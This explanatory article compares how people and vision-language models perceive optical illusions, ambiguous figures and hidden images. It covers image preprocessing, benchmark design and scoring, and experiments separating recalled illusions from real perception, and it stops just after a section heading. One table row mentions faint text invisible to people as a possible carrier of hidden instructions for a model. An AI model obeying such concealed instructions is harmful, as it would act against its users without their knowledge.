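# How humans and vision-language models see illusions and hidden images differently

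## What people and models take from an image

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read scanned documents, check posts for forbidden content and operate computers from screenshots. In most of these uses, people assume that the model takes from an image roughly what a person would. That assumption is weakest for three kinds of picture: optical illusions, ambiguous figures (drawings with two incompatible readings, such as the duck-rabbit) and hidden images (scenes containing a second layer, such as a word, that people find by squinting or stepping back). Perceptual divergence is the general term for cases in which a person and a model report different content from the same image file.

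### Why these pictures work on people

People use an object's surroundings to work out what it is like. A leaf reflects different wavelengths at noon and at sunset, yet people see green both times because the visual system corrects for the lighting. The same correction produces illusions. Scientific American's *What Does an AI Do When It Sees an Optical Illusion?* describes a photograph of sashimi that still looks pink under a blue filter.

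Context alters apparent length too. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length end in fins. The line whose fins form arrowheads looks shorter than the line whose fins open outwards. The fins are the inducer, the part of the figure that causes the false appearance. A version without fins serves as a control image. According to *The Müller-Lyer Illusion in a Computational Model of Biological Object Recognition*, the strength of the effect varies with the angle of the fins, the length of the line and the viewing time, and psychologists still dispute its cause.

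The effect persists even for someone who has measured the lines and knows they are equal. *Beyond type 1 vs. type 2 processing* quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on this point: "you cannot decide to see the lines as equal". One explanation is encapsulation, the idea that perception runs without access to what the viewer believes, which *Insuppressible cognitions in the reflexive imagery task* introduces with this same figure. But as *Cognitive Penetration and Predictive Coding* argues, the fact that some illusions resist belief does not show that belief never affects perception, and a single case in which it does would disprove that general claim.

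Long practice may also make people less susceptible to illusions, which knowledge alone cannot do. *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* found that radiologists and reporting radiographers were less susceptible than people without such training to the Müller-Lyer and two other illusions, but not to a fourth. Radiography students did no better than psychology students, which suggests that the advantage comes from practice rather than talent, but with only 12 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

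An illusion raises two questions with different right answers because its appearance differs from its measurements. For the standard Müller-Lyer figure, the answer to the physical question, "Which line is longer?", is "neither", while the answer to the appearance question, "Which line looks longer?", is the line with the tails. *Illusion as a Cognitive Clash Rooted in Perception* stresses that a viewer cannot discover that the lines are equal just by looking. The viewer needs a ruler, a caption or a change to the display. A VLM that answers "equal" is therefore right about the physical question and wrong about the appearance question, and a test that doesn't specify which question it is asking can mark that answer right or wrong.

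Familiarity with an illusion can also cause errors. *Beyond type 1 vs. type 2 processing* observes that if someone lengthens the apparently longer of two equal lines by 5 percent, too little to notice, a viewer who knows the illusion will still say the lines are equal. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* that VLMs make this mistake even when the change is obvious to people.

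Ambiguous figures don't have to make anything look different from how it is. The lines of the duck-rabbit fit a duck and a rabbit equally well, and people see one at a time and switch between them.

Hidden images depend on how vision handles coarse and fine detail. Spatial frequency measures how finely brightness varies across an image: fur and thin lines are high frequency, the outline of a head or a large letter is low frequency. A low-pass filter removes the fine detail and keeps the large shapes, as blurring does. A high-pass filter does the reverse. Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, used the two filters to put two pictures into one:

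H = I₁ · G₁ + I₂ · (1 − G₂)

Here I₁ is the picture for distant viewing and G₁ is a low-pass filter, while I₂ is the picture for close viewing and 1 − G₂ is a high-pass filter. The filters multiply the pictures' frequencies, not their pixels. One of the resulting images shows a tiger up close and a cheetah from far away. As the viewer steps back, the image takes up a smaller angle at the eye, until the finest detail is too small to resolve and the coarse picture remains. Oliva and colleagues report that while one reading dominates, it is almost impossible to switch to the other at will, so the viewer has to move to see it.

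Brady and Oliva (2012), in *Spatial Frequency Integration During Active Perception*, had eight people judge hybrid faces from 12 fixed distances between half a metre and six metres, and also while walking. When walking backwards, they kept seeing the fine face for about a metre beyond the point where their judgements at fixed distances predicted a switch to the coarse one. They showed no such lag when walking forwards. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SMSP*, saw people adjust in a similar way to hidden letters and digits. The background texture drew their attention first, and then they squinted or moved back. What people see in a hidden image therefore depends on where they stand and what they saw a moment earlier. A model receives one file at one size unless a tool alters it and sends it again.

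### From image file to written answer

The service that runs a model may shrink an image before the model processes it. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, GPT-6 Astra keeps a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image at full size by default but shrinks it to fit within 512 × 512 pixels at the "low" detail setting. Anthropic's limits vary by model. According to its *Vision* guide, a screenshot of 3,840 × 2,160 pixels is reduced to 1,456 × 819 on older Claude models and to 2,576 × 1,449 on newer ones. Neither company's models process the file's metadata, so a caption stored there doesn't reach them.

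Suppose the square image contains a horizontal black line, one pixel thick, on a white background, and the software halves the length of each side. If it averages each block of four pixels, the black (0) and neighbouring white (255) become a grey of about 128, leaving the line one pixel thick with half its contrast. If it keeps every second row, the line either survives intact or disappears, depending on which row it was in. The older Claude limit shrinks the large screenshot so much that each new pixel covers about 2.6 old ones in each direction, and averaging then leaves such a line with at most 38 percent of its contrast. An illusion figure with very thin fins can lose part of its inducer this way, so the model receives an image closer to the control than the one the person saw.

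Shrinking an image acts as a low-pass filter, but usually a weak one. An image can carry at most one cycle of light and dark for every two pixels of width, so halving a width of 1,024 pixels lowers the limit from 512 cycles per image to 256. One of the hybrids that Oliva and colleagues analyse has cut-offs at 16 and 48 cycles per image, so both its layers would survive almost unchanged. Removing everything above 48 cycles would require shrinking the picture to about 96 pixels. Routine resizing therefore doesn't have the same effect for a model as stepping back has for a person, although stronger shrinking sometimes can. *SemVink* (2025) reports that downsampling exposed hidden content that VLMs had missed in the original.

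Next the system cuts the image into square patches. GPT-6 Astra's patches are 32 pixels wide, so the image yields 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them. Claude's are 28 pixels wide, which does not divide evenly into 1,024, so the count rounds up to 37 on each side, or 1,369 in all. Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, starts with 16-pixel patches and merges each group of four into one unit for the language model. The formula in *VTCBench* (2025) gives 4,096 patches and 1,024 units for this image. Cutting loses no information, but it splits large shapes across many patches. A hidden letter 600 pixels tall spans about 19 rows of 32-pixel patches, and there may be no single patch that contains anything resembling part of a letter.

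A vision encoder then turns the patches into vectors, lists of numbers that summarise what each patch shows in relation to its surroundings. Most of what researchers know about this stage and the later ones comes from open models. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), that model's encoder began as SigLIP-2, a network trained on images paired with text. This kind of training rewards the encoder for capturing features that captions mention, so the vectors are less certain to include details that captions leave out.

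The vectors still have to enter the language model. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole chain as one formula:

VLM(x, σ) = LM(FLAT(CONN(ψ(x)), φ(σ)))

The vision encoder ψ turns the image x into vectors, and the connector CONN projects them into the format of the language model's word vectors. φ turns the question σ into word vectors, and FLAT joins image and question into one sequence. The language model LM then predicts the answer piece by piece.

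The connector often compresses the image. Given 576 patches, the open model LLaVA passes on 576 vectors, Qwen2.5-VL passes on 144 and Idefics2 passes on 64. To find out what the projection changes, Li and colleagues compared each image's nearest neighbours, the images whose vectors most resemble its own, before and after projection. About half the neighbours changed for LLaVA and Idefics2, and nearly 90 percent for Qwen2.5-VL. Such changes can be improvements as well as losses. In a test of retrieving matching bird photographs, the success rate within the first five results fell from 21.8 to 17.2 percent for LLaVA after projection and rose from 11.7 to 26.4 percent for Qwen2.5-VL. Li and colleagues got better evidence of real loss by training a separate network to rebuild the original patch vectors from the projected ones. The patches it rebuilt badly helped to explain wrong answers. In one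 photograph, several of those patches lay on the number that LLaVA misread.

In the language model's input, the image usually comes before the question, and each position in the sequence can draw only on earlier ones. The vectors that represent the image therefore cannot depend on the question, as Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) note in *Encoded but Unused*. A person who hears that a picture hides a word can look again with that in mind. The model can attend to different image vectors for different questions, but it cannot change the vectors themselves.

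A VLM can answer wrongly even when its internal vectors contain evidence for the right answer. Veikherman and colleagues asked two VLMs about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the vectors, to detect this evidence. They estimate that it was present in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen2.5-VL's. Because a probe can pick up accidental cues, they also derived conservative lower bounds of 77.5 and 61.0 percent. Both models are small by current standards and the photographs were ordinary ones, so the shares could well differ for larger models or for illusions. It is less clear where in the language model the evidence is lost. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that the information needed to outline objects builds up over the first two-thirds of the layers and then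 drops steeply.

Vision-language models have trouble with images partly because they rely on words. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models match a reference shape to one of four options. With familiar shapes such as stars, the small Qwen3-VL-2B scored 97.3 percent when it reasoned in words first. With random squiggles, which have no names, it scored 29.0 percent when answering directly, close to chance, although a simple comparison of its internal vectors identified the right squiggle 74.2 percent of the time. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B scored 57.1 percent on squiggles, but its score fell by 19.4 points when it was told to think step by step. Shahgir and colleagues attribute such drops to invented descriptions that mislead the model. They regard the weakness as a learned shortcut, since models trained directly on the matching task improved more than models that only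 learned made-up names for the shapes.

### Kinds of divergence

A person and a model can part ways at any of these stages, and the result takes one of four forms.

| Outcome | Example | A likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees it and the model does not | A word that the large shapes of a landscape form | Fine texture dominates the model's reading |
| The model reads it and the person does not | Very pale text on a white page, a possible carrier for hidden instructions | The pixel values hold a contrast too faint for the eye |
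| Both see it but report it differently | The person says that one Müller-Lyer line looks longer, the model that the lines are equal | One answers the appearance question, the other the physical question |
| Both report the same thing for different reasons | Both call the blue-filtered sashimi pink | The person's vision corrects for the light; the model may know what colour sashimi usually is |

Perceptual divergence covers only differences between what a person and a model report, so matching reports do not count. They still matter, because the two may disagree on the next image. A model that correctly names the colour of a fish under a blue filter may have corrected for the lighting or relied on knowing the fish's usual colour. A plain disc under the same filter could show which, because it has no usual colour.

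### What a written answer can show

The sashimi answer came from GPT-4V, an early VLM from OpenAI. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a computer engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the photograph and showed it to the model, which answered as a person would. The picture had never been online, so the model could not have memorised it, but it could still have drawn on general knowledge of sashimi. Papailiopoulos told Scientific American that the test "was not a scientific study".

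The main methodological difficulty in this field is that a VLM's report is text, and a model can produce fitting text without using the image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested this by asking models about images without supplying them. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details over 60 percent of the time on average. On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept 70 to 80 percent of their with-image accuracy when the images were removed. Chance accounts for some of that, since a model that scores 60 percent on four-option questions would keep over two-fifths of its score by guessing at random. But chance cannot explain why a small text-only model, trained on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, beat both the leading VLMs and human radiologists on unseen questions from the same set. Lan (2026), in *Seeing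 without Looking*, found a milder effect in open models that did receive the images. Removing a substantial share of the image tokens, the units that carry the picture into the language model, barely lowered scores on a widely used test for hallucination.

In studies of people, behavioural responses are only proxies for perception, because memory or judgement may have produced them, as Lammers, de Haan and Pinto (2017) point out in *No Evidence of Narrowly Defined Cognitive Penetrability in Unambiguous Vision*. *Susceptibility to Ebbinghaus and Müller-Lyer illusions in autistic children* found that autistic and typically developing children were equally susceptible when the method reduced the influence of decision habits. This suggests that group differences may come from how children choose an answer rather than from what they see. Researchers can run some checks on a VLM that they can't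 run on a child, such as withholding the image to see whether the answer changes, or examining the model's internal vectors.

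## Benchmark scores on illusions and everyday images

Most of the large-scale evidence on VLMs and illusions comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. A model's score depends partly on the key. For an illusion, the key can be based on either what is physically in the image or how the image appears, and two benchmarks from 2023 use opposite standards.

### One figure, two answer keys

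In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle surrounded by large circles looks smaller than a circle of the same size surrounded by small ones. In *HallusionBench*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) ask whether the right orange circle is the same size as the left one, and their answer key is based on the circles' measured sizes. In *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) also use a figure with two orange circles, but their answer key is based on what people see.

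| Answer about the two equal circles | Key that follows measurements | Key that follows appearance |
|---|---|---|
| "The same size" | Right | Not humanlike |
| "Different sizes" | Wrong | Humanlike, if the model calls the circles equal in the control image |

The condition in the last cell matters because Zhang and colleagues pair each illusion with a control image. A model that also calls the circles different in the control image has failed to compare them correctly, so its answer isn't evidence for or against the model seeing the illusion.

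Zhang and colleagues ask models whether two objects are the same, but give no credit for a true answer to the literal question. If a model became better at measuring, it would score higher against a key based on actual measurements but agree less with people's answers.

### The first illusion benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues edited 16 illusion figures into 100 images and 1,600 test items, then tested four families of small VLMs in 12 sizes. In the same-or-different task, the models gave the humanlike pair of answers 15.6 percent of the time on average. They called the objects the same both with and without the illusion 35.4 percent of the time. The remaining answers, about half, were unusable because the models either gave nonsense or failed to recognize identical objects as the same when no illusion was present.

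Larger models tended to agree with people more often. In the Unified-IO family, humanlike answers rose from 33 for the smallest model to 142 for the largest. But the evidence for this trend is limited. In the LLaVA family, humanlike answers fell from 13 to 6 as the model grew, and the statistical support comes from only two families with four sizes each. The form of the task also mattered. When the models had to draw a box around "the smaller ball" instead of answering in words, the best agreement with people was 44.5 percent, against 14.0 percent on the comparable spoken-style questions. Nobody outside the research team checked that the edited figures still fooled people.

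HallusionBench also covers charts, maps and posters, and only 144 of its 1,129 yes-or-no questions concern illusions. Half of those show an original figure and half an edited version. Under the main score, a question counts as solved only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the image. Across all topics, not just illusions, GPT-4V solved 31.42 percent of questions, while random answers solved 15.60 percent. Guan and colleagues found that GPT-4V recognised the famous illusions by name but failed on the edited versions. They suspect that it answered from memory.

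In *IllusionVQA*, Shahgir, Sayeed and colleagues (2024) tried to keep models from answering from memory. They collected more than 3,500 illusion images from the web and removed those that GPT-4V could already describe correctly. This and other checks left 374 images, for which they wrote multiple-choice questions. Given four worked examples, GPT-4V answered 62.99 percent of the 435 test questions correctly, compared with 91.03 percent for the majority vote of three people.

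People scored lower than GPT-4V in two categories, however: illusions of size (63.04 percent against 69.57) and illusions of colour (60.87 percent against 82.61). The answer key used the measured sizes and colours, so people lost points for seeing the illusions as people normally do. The two categories hold only 46 and 23 questions, but they show that "below human level" means little when a test counts normal human vision as an error. The human lead came from other material, such as drawings of impossible objects (98.51 percent against 58.96) and hidden figures (100 percent against 46.67).

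The filter also biases the comparison between models against GPT-4V, because it removed examples GPT-4V understood whether or not its rivals did. GPT-4V still beat Gemini Pro by ten points. Shahgir and colleagues later reported scores of 71.72 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 67.12 percent for GPT-4o on a poster, so newer models had closed part of the gap with humans within months.

A second task in IllusionVQA put two line drawings side by side and asked which was geometrically impossible. People were right every time on a sample of 200. GPT-4V scored 49.7 percent at best, where guessing gives 25 percent. To test whether the format caused the errors, Shahgir and colleagues used it to ask which of two sports cars was a given brand. GPT-4V and Gemini Pro both scored 100 percent, which showed that they could tell left from right and compare two pictures, and that their difficulty was with the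 impossible geometry.

### Trap images and answers without images

*IllusionBench+* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the next large set, added 19 trap images, which resemble classic illusions but have different measurements, so a memorised answer would be wrong. The full set has 1,051 images with 5,548 question-answer pairs. More than half the images are photographs of real scenes, such as a man who seems to drink from a giant can because the can is much closer to the camera. The set also has 26 Ishihara plates, the discs of coloured dots that opticians use to test for colour blindness.

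GPT-4o, the best of the models tested, got 80.59 percent of the true-or-false questions and 76.75 percent of the multiple-choice questions right. Two human evaluators averaged 92.34 and 89.75 percent. On true-or-false questions about the trap images, people scored 100 percent and GPT-4o scored 50 percent, which is chance level. Five weaker open models scored slightly higher, all at exactly 52.63 percent, probably because they gave the same answer to every statement. The question format can also change a model's score considerably. On the plates, Qwen-VL-Plus, a model from Alibaba, scored 98.00 percent in true-or-false form and 64.10 percent in multiple-choice form.

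IllusionBench+ also contains 245 images without illusions, so illusions and ordinary pictures can be compared in the same test. The gap between GPT-4o's score and the human score, in percentage points, was as follows.

| Type of image | True or false | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Classic illusions | 14.8 | 21.2 |
| Illusions in real scenes | 9.2 | 10.9 |
| No illusion | 12.6 | 10.2 |

GPT-4o trailed people by more on classic illusions than on ordinary images, clearly so on multiple-choice questions. On photographed illusions, the gap was no wider than on ordinary images. Most of GPT-4o's gap on illusions was therefore also present on ordinary images.

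*Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) introduced VIA-Bench, which tests a later generation of models with 1,004 multiple-choice questions on five kinds of illusion and on anomalies such as a hand with six fingers. People averaged 93.30 percent. Gemini 3 Pro came first among more than 20 models with 69.23 percent, and OpenAI's o3 followed with 60.20 percent. Instructions to reason step by step did not improve Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which was 55.01 percent without them and between 54 and 55 percent with them.

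Scores varied widely by category. On geometric and spatial illusions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored about 97 percent, close to the human score of 98.75. On anomalies, no model reached 45 percent, while people scored 87.45. The strangest results came from motion illusions, which are still images that seem to move. GPT-4-Turbo answered 87.95 percent of those questions correctly without seeing any image. The open model InternVL3.5 scored 82.69 percent in its 8-billion-parameter version and 4.49 percent in its 38-billion-parameter version. This gap is hard to explain by differences in visual ability, since random guessing would score about 33 percent. More likely, many of these questions share an answer that follows from general knowledge, such as that a printed picture cannot move, and some models habitually give that answer while others don't.

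Scores also depended on how the answers were marked. Gemini 3 Pro got 69.87 percent of the motion questions right under a strict rule that looked for the option letter, and 99.36 percent when another language model judged the same answers.

### Tests of ordinary images

Three benchmarks from late 2026 tested whether models do well on ordinary pictures that people find easy, as they should if their weakness were specific to illusions. GPT-6 Astra was evaluated on all three.

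*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 short questions that can be answered just by looking: reading text, following a line through crossings, counting, comparing shapes, and telling a mirror image from the original. Each question had to pass review by three adults, who answered it independently within 60 seconds. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of eight models, at 65.6 percent, even with credit given if any of three tries was right. No model scored above 27.5 percent on counting.

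Some of the published failures resemble what happens with famous illusions. One comic-book bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto", but four leading models read it as "Grito", the Spanish for "shout", on every try. Another picture hides a panda in zigzag stripes, and GPT-6 Astra answered "cat", "cat" and "tiger". Su and colleagues say that the models picked up the shape of the ears and the colour of the stripes but missed the outline. A third picture has 106 matching rings, and GPT-6 Astra counted 56, 78 and 121 in three tries. Counting that many rings within a 60-second limit would be hard for a person, so "easy for people" may not hold for every question.

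Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their test has 544 prompts, 58 percent of them with images, on elementary skills such as counting mugs or naming the colours of letters in a neon sign. The top five of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. Errors in visual perception still accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. In 40 percent of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

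Extra reasoning helped far less with these errors than with others. A model that misreads a picture cannot easily correct the mistake by thinking longer. Kelly and colleagues group their prompts into families of four near-identical tasks and count a family as solved only if the model gets all four right on four tries each. When they cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score by this measure fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on vision.

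People and models also found different tasks hard. Human raters did best on vision (84 percent) and worst on mathematical and symbolic tasks (76 percent), which they did without a calculator. Models did best on the mathematical tasks (98 percent) and worst on vision (83 percent). Across 19 finer categories, the correlation between human and model rankings was −0.64, where −1 would be a complete reversal. The human and model percentages are not comparable, because the human figures cover all 315 candidate questions and the model figures cover only the 136 that were kept.

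In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested inferences that people make at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone in a video stops running after a bus. They rejected any question that a sharper view of the picture would answer. On the remaining 522 image and video tasks, people scored 93.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6 percent. Without the images or videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6 percent, so it needs them to do well on this test, unlike on the motion questions in VIA-Bench.

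Even here, Guo and colleagues attribute 53 percent of the failures to perception, such as misjudging an object's size or the way it faces. Another 41 percent came from misjudging something the picture implies but does not show, and only 5 percent from faulty logic. Tools that let a model crop and re-inspect the picture helped, but the best combination reached only 59.3 percent on a subset of 388 tasks. With the tools, missed cues fell from 154 to 110, but cases in which the model took two things that overlap in the flat picture to be aligned in depth fell only from 102 to 101. The giant beer can is the same kind of error. A photograph does not record depth, and people infer it from context more reliably than models do.

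Illusions therefore do not seem to be a special weakness of models, which also misjudge sizes, depths and counts in everyday pictures. Well-known illusions add the problem that a model can have learned the answer in advance. Ordinary pictures have a milder version of this problem, as the misread "cirto" shows.

### How selection sets the score

The late-2026 tests give conflicting results on how well models do easy visual tasks. Differences between models don't explain the conflict, because the scores of a single model, GPT-6 Astra, differed by more than 40 points across the tests.

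| | Humanity's First Exam | HumanSightBench | Humanity's Sixth Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% on a single try | 65.6% if any of three tries is right | 53.6% on a single try |
| People | 90.8% | No overall score | 93.1% |
| Human filter | At least three of four raters right | All three reviewers right | Unanimous approval in three review rounds |
| Model filter | At least one failure by a panel of mid-2026 models | Removal of questions that models had mastered | None described |

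The scoring rules cannot explain the gap between the first two columns, because HumanSightBench has the more lenient rule. Content explains some of the gap, since The First Exam includes text-only prompts, while every HumanSightBench question has an image and 71 percent of its questions involve text in images, charts or shapes. The larger cause is probably that both teams kept questions that models fail but defined failure differently.

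Kelly and colleagues admitted an initial question if any of five models got it wrong in any of four tries. Even a question that each model answers correctly 95 percent of the time would have about a 64 percent chance of getting in, because the chance that all 20 tries succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. The panel also consisted of models from the first half of 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with two newer ones added for the variants. Sixteen of the 18 models in the final ranking came out after the questions were finished. The exam thus selects for occasional mistakes by older models, which newer models make less often.

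Su and colleagues removed questions from HumanSightBench that models had already mastered. They don't name the screening models or the threshold, and they acknowledge that the effect on the rankings is unknown. If a model solves 9,500 of 10,000 easy questions and the screening discards 8,500 of the solved ones, its score drops from 95 percent to 67 percent on the remaining 1,500, even though the model hasn't changed. It is unknown whether the real filter was this severe, but a model that scored 65.6 percent on the remaining questions could have scored much higher on the original set.

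Question selection also raised the human score. On all 315 candidate questions for the First Exam, individual raters were right 80.3 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four raters had solved, along with others that failed a quality check. On the remaining questions, the same answers were 90.8 percent correct. The raters' answers therefore both determined which questions stayed and supplied the human baseline. The best models still beat this baseline on the exam, which mixes text and images, and would have beaten the original 80.3 percent by more.

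Humanity's Sixth Sense is the most informative of the three on this point. Its reviewers cut 3,466 draft questions to 522, removing those that were unclear, had disputed answers or relied on plain perception. Guo and colleagues don't describe keeping any question because a model had failed it. Requiring reviewers to agree favours people, so the 40-point gap is probably somewhat too wide. But none of the gap comes from picking questions that models get wrong, unless the annotators did so informally as they wrote.

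### What an average hides

One unusual category can change which model has the higher average. In VIA-Bench, o4-mini ranks just above Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 55.19 to 55.01 percent. Without the motion illusions, most of which a text-only model could answer without seeing the images, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by about 57 to 47 percent. A category's size also limits how much it can affect the total. Counting makes up 131 of HumanSightBench's 2,876 questions, so if GPT-6 Astra's counting score rose from 27.5 to 100 percent, its total would rise by only 3.3 points.

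Average scores can also hide opposite errors. If half of a test's images are equal-line illusions and half are edited versions in which the lines really differ, a model that always answers "equal" and one that always answers "different" both get half the answers right. VI-Probe, a set of controlled illusion tests from 2026, found that averages do hide errors of this kind. Both models would fail under HallusionBench's rule, which requires the right answer for every version of an image. This rule is one reason HallusionBench scores are so low.

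Scoring several answers together can raise or lower a model's score. One HumanSightBench question asks which of five directions a fox is looking in, and a model that guesses at random has about a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³) of being right at least once in three tries. The strict family score in the First Exam has the opposite effect and magnifies small differences. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families. GPT-6.2 Astra fails nearly the same prompts every time. It gets 97.9 percent of prompts right at least once in four tries and 97.5 percent right all four times, so asking again would seldom help.

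None of these benchmarks draws its pictures at random from those people send to VLMs. Their error rates apply to selected questions, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a VLM is to give a wrong answer about a user's photograph of a street or a receipt.

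## Controlled experiments that separate seeing an illusion from remembering it

Famous illusions appear in the training data of VLMs with captions that explain them, so a model that recognises the Müller-Lyer figure can say whether the lines are equal and which one looks longer without comparing them. The answer "they are equal" could come from an accurate comparison or a remembered caption, and "the line with the tails looks longer" could come from a distortion like the human one or from the same caption.

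To tell these sources apart, an experimenter needs pictures for which looking and remembering give different answers. Four experiments published between December 2024 and November 2026 used such pictures, with increasingly strict controls.

### Look-alikes that contain no illusion

The simplest method is to remove the illusion but keep the figure looking familiar. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, did this with ten well-known figures. Ullman gave the Müller-Lyer arrows shafts of very different lengths, and put real grey blobs at the crossings of a grid that normally makes people see phantom ones. An ordinary duck replaced the duck-rabbit, and an elephant with normal legs replaced the one whose legs nobody can count. Ullman calls these illusion-illusions because they fool only viewers who mistake them for the originals.

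Eight models answered a short question about each picture, such as "Which is longer, the blue line or the red line?" Ullman gave an answer one point if it matched what a person would say. An answer about a genuine illusion could either report the false appearance or explain the trick, but an answer about a look-alike had to report what the picture actually showed.

GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro recognised the genuine illusions, but they also treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. For example, they said that two obviously different circles only seemed different. The five smaller models made this mistake less consistently, but they scored mediocrely on every kind of picture, so there was no sign that they perceived the images more accurately.

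Ullman then put the words "In the following visual illusion" before each question, and the three leading models treated all or nearly all the look-alikes as illusions. This result is weaker evidence than the first, because the added phrase is false for a look-alike, and a model that accepts it may be deferring to the user instead of misreading the picture.

The three leading models also called several of the control images illusions. These images were bare versions of each task, such as two plain blocks of different brightness, which Ullman included to check that the models could do the task. Memory of a particular figure can't explain these errors, because the controls had hardly any figure to recognise. The questions alone may have prompted them, since people rarely ask which of two blocks is brighter unless there is a catch. The experiment established that the error exists, but with ten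 illusions, one person scoring the answers and no human participants, it did not establish how common the error is or what causes it.

### Asking separately what is there and what appears

Ullman's questions did not specify whether a model should report the measurements or the appearance. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, asked about both. They used one prompt to ask for the figure's actual features, "regardless of how it appears subjectively to you", and another to ask for its apparent features, whatever the model thought was really there. Each question had three fixed answers to choose from, so scoring required no judgement.

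Their 112 images cover 14 illusions and include 28 genuine illusions, 28 fake ones and 56 controls without inducers. In a fake Ebbinghaus figure, the circle that would look bigger because of its surroundings really is bigger. The correct answer to the appearance question is the same for the genuine and fake figures, but the correct answer to the physical question changes from "the same size" to "the left one is bigger". A model that repeats the textbook answer will therefore get the physical question wrong for the fake figure, even though it gets the appearance question right.

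Shinozaki and colleagues also tested the pictures on 52 people and took the most common answer to each question as the human answer. They dropped the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make the upper of two equal bars look longer, because only 28.9 percent of participants saw any difference between the bars in the researchers' drawing. For the fake illusions and the controls, the human answers were always right. For the genuine illusions, people got both questions right on 62.5 percent of images. On the rest, they got only the appearance right, meaning the illusion fooled them.

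On the genuine illusions, GPT-4o beat that figure, with both answers right for 21 of 28 images, and Claude 3.5 nearly matched it with 17. The fakes undid this impression. Shinozaki and colleagues looked only at the fakes whose genuine twins a model had got fully right:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake illusions considered | 21 | 17 |
| Both answers right | 3 | 0 |
| Only the appearance right | 17 | 16 |
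| Both answers right on the matching controls | 11 | 2 |

The two models differ in the last row. Removing the inducers (the surrounding circles and fins) raised GPT-4o from 3 fully correct images to 11, so they were causing many of its errors, as the memory explanation predicts. Claude 3.5 failed almost as often without them, on bare shapes of different sizes, where there was no famous figure to remember. Shinozaki and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion about prior knowledge to "at least GPT-4o".

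They suggest that the models may tend to call two shapes the same. That doesn't fit Claude's answers well, because on 15 of the 17 controls it correctly said that the two shapes *appeared* different, but wrongly said that they *were* the same. A general tendency to answer "the same" would have made both answers wrong. The prompt is a more likely cause, because an instruction to ignore how a figure appears implies that its appearance is misleading, much as Ullman's added phrase did. Claude may have detected the difference and then discounted it.

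### Graded changes and matched controls

VI-Probe (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test set that varies the real difference between the compared objects in steps. It covers 27 illusions: 11 of size and length, 7 of brightness and colour, and 9 of orientation, such as straight lines that look bent. The released images include 290 originals and 2,900 altered versions, in which the compared objects really differ. Each of these has a matched control without inducers. For the Müller-Lyer figure, the strength of the change takes ten values from 0.5 to 1.5, skipping 1.0. This suggests that the number is the ratio of the two lengths, in which case the changes range from 10 to 50 percent.

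The questions are about physical properties, such as "Are the two black lines of equal length?" Each model also got the reverse question, whether the lines differ, and an image counted as correct only if the model answered both questions correctly. A model that always says yes therefore scores zero, and one that answers at random scores 25 percent.

Sun and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. GPT-5 got 91.72 percent of the original illusions right and 4.45 percent of the altered ones. This drop alone doesn't prove that GPT-5 was remembering the illusions, since it may be bad at noticing differences. The controls measured that weakness with plain shapes. GPT-5 got 96.55 percent right when the shapes were equal and 52.24 percent when they differed.

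The illusion multiplier R compares the two falls:

R = |A(original) − A(altered)| / (|A(control) − A(altered control)| + 0.001)

A is the share of images a model gets right, and the 0.001 prevents division by zero. For GPT-5, the numerator is 91.72 − 4.45 = 87.27 points and the denominator is 96.55 − 52.24 = 44.31 points, which gives about 1.97. Altering the figure lowered GPT-5's accuracy about twice as much when the inducers were present as it did on plain shapes, where no illusion could be recalled.

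Sun and colleagues take an R well above 1, like GPT-5's, to mean that memory overrides sight. Claude Opus 4.1 fell by 40.38 points on illusions and 39.80 on controls, giving an R of 1.01, which they interpret as competition between memory and sight. The Qwen models all had values below 1, which they attribute to weak vision.

### Why R does not identify a cause

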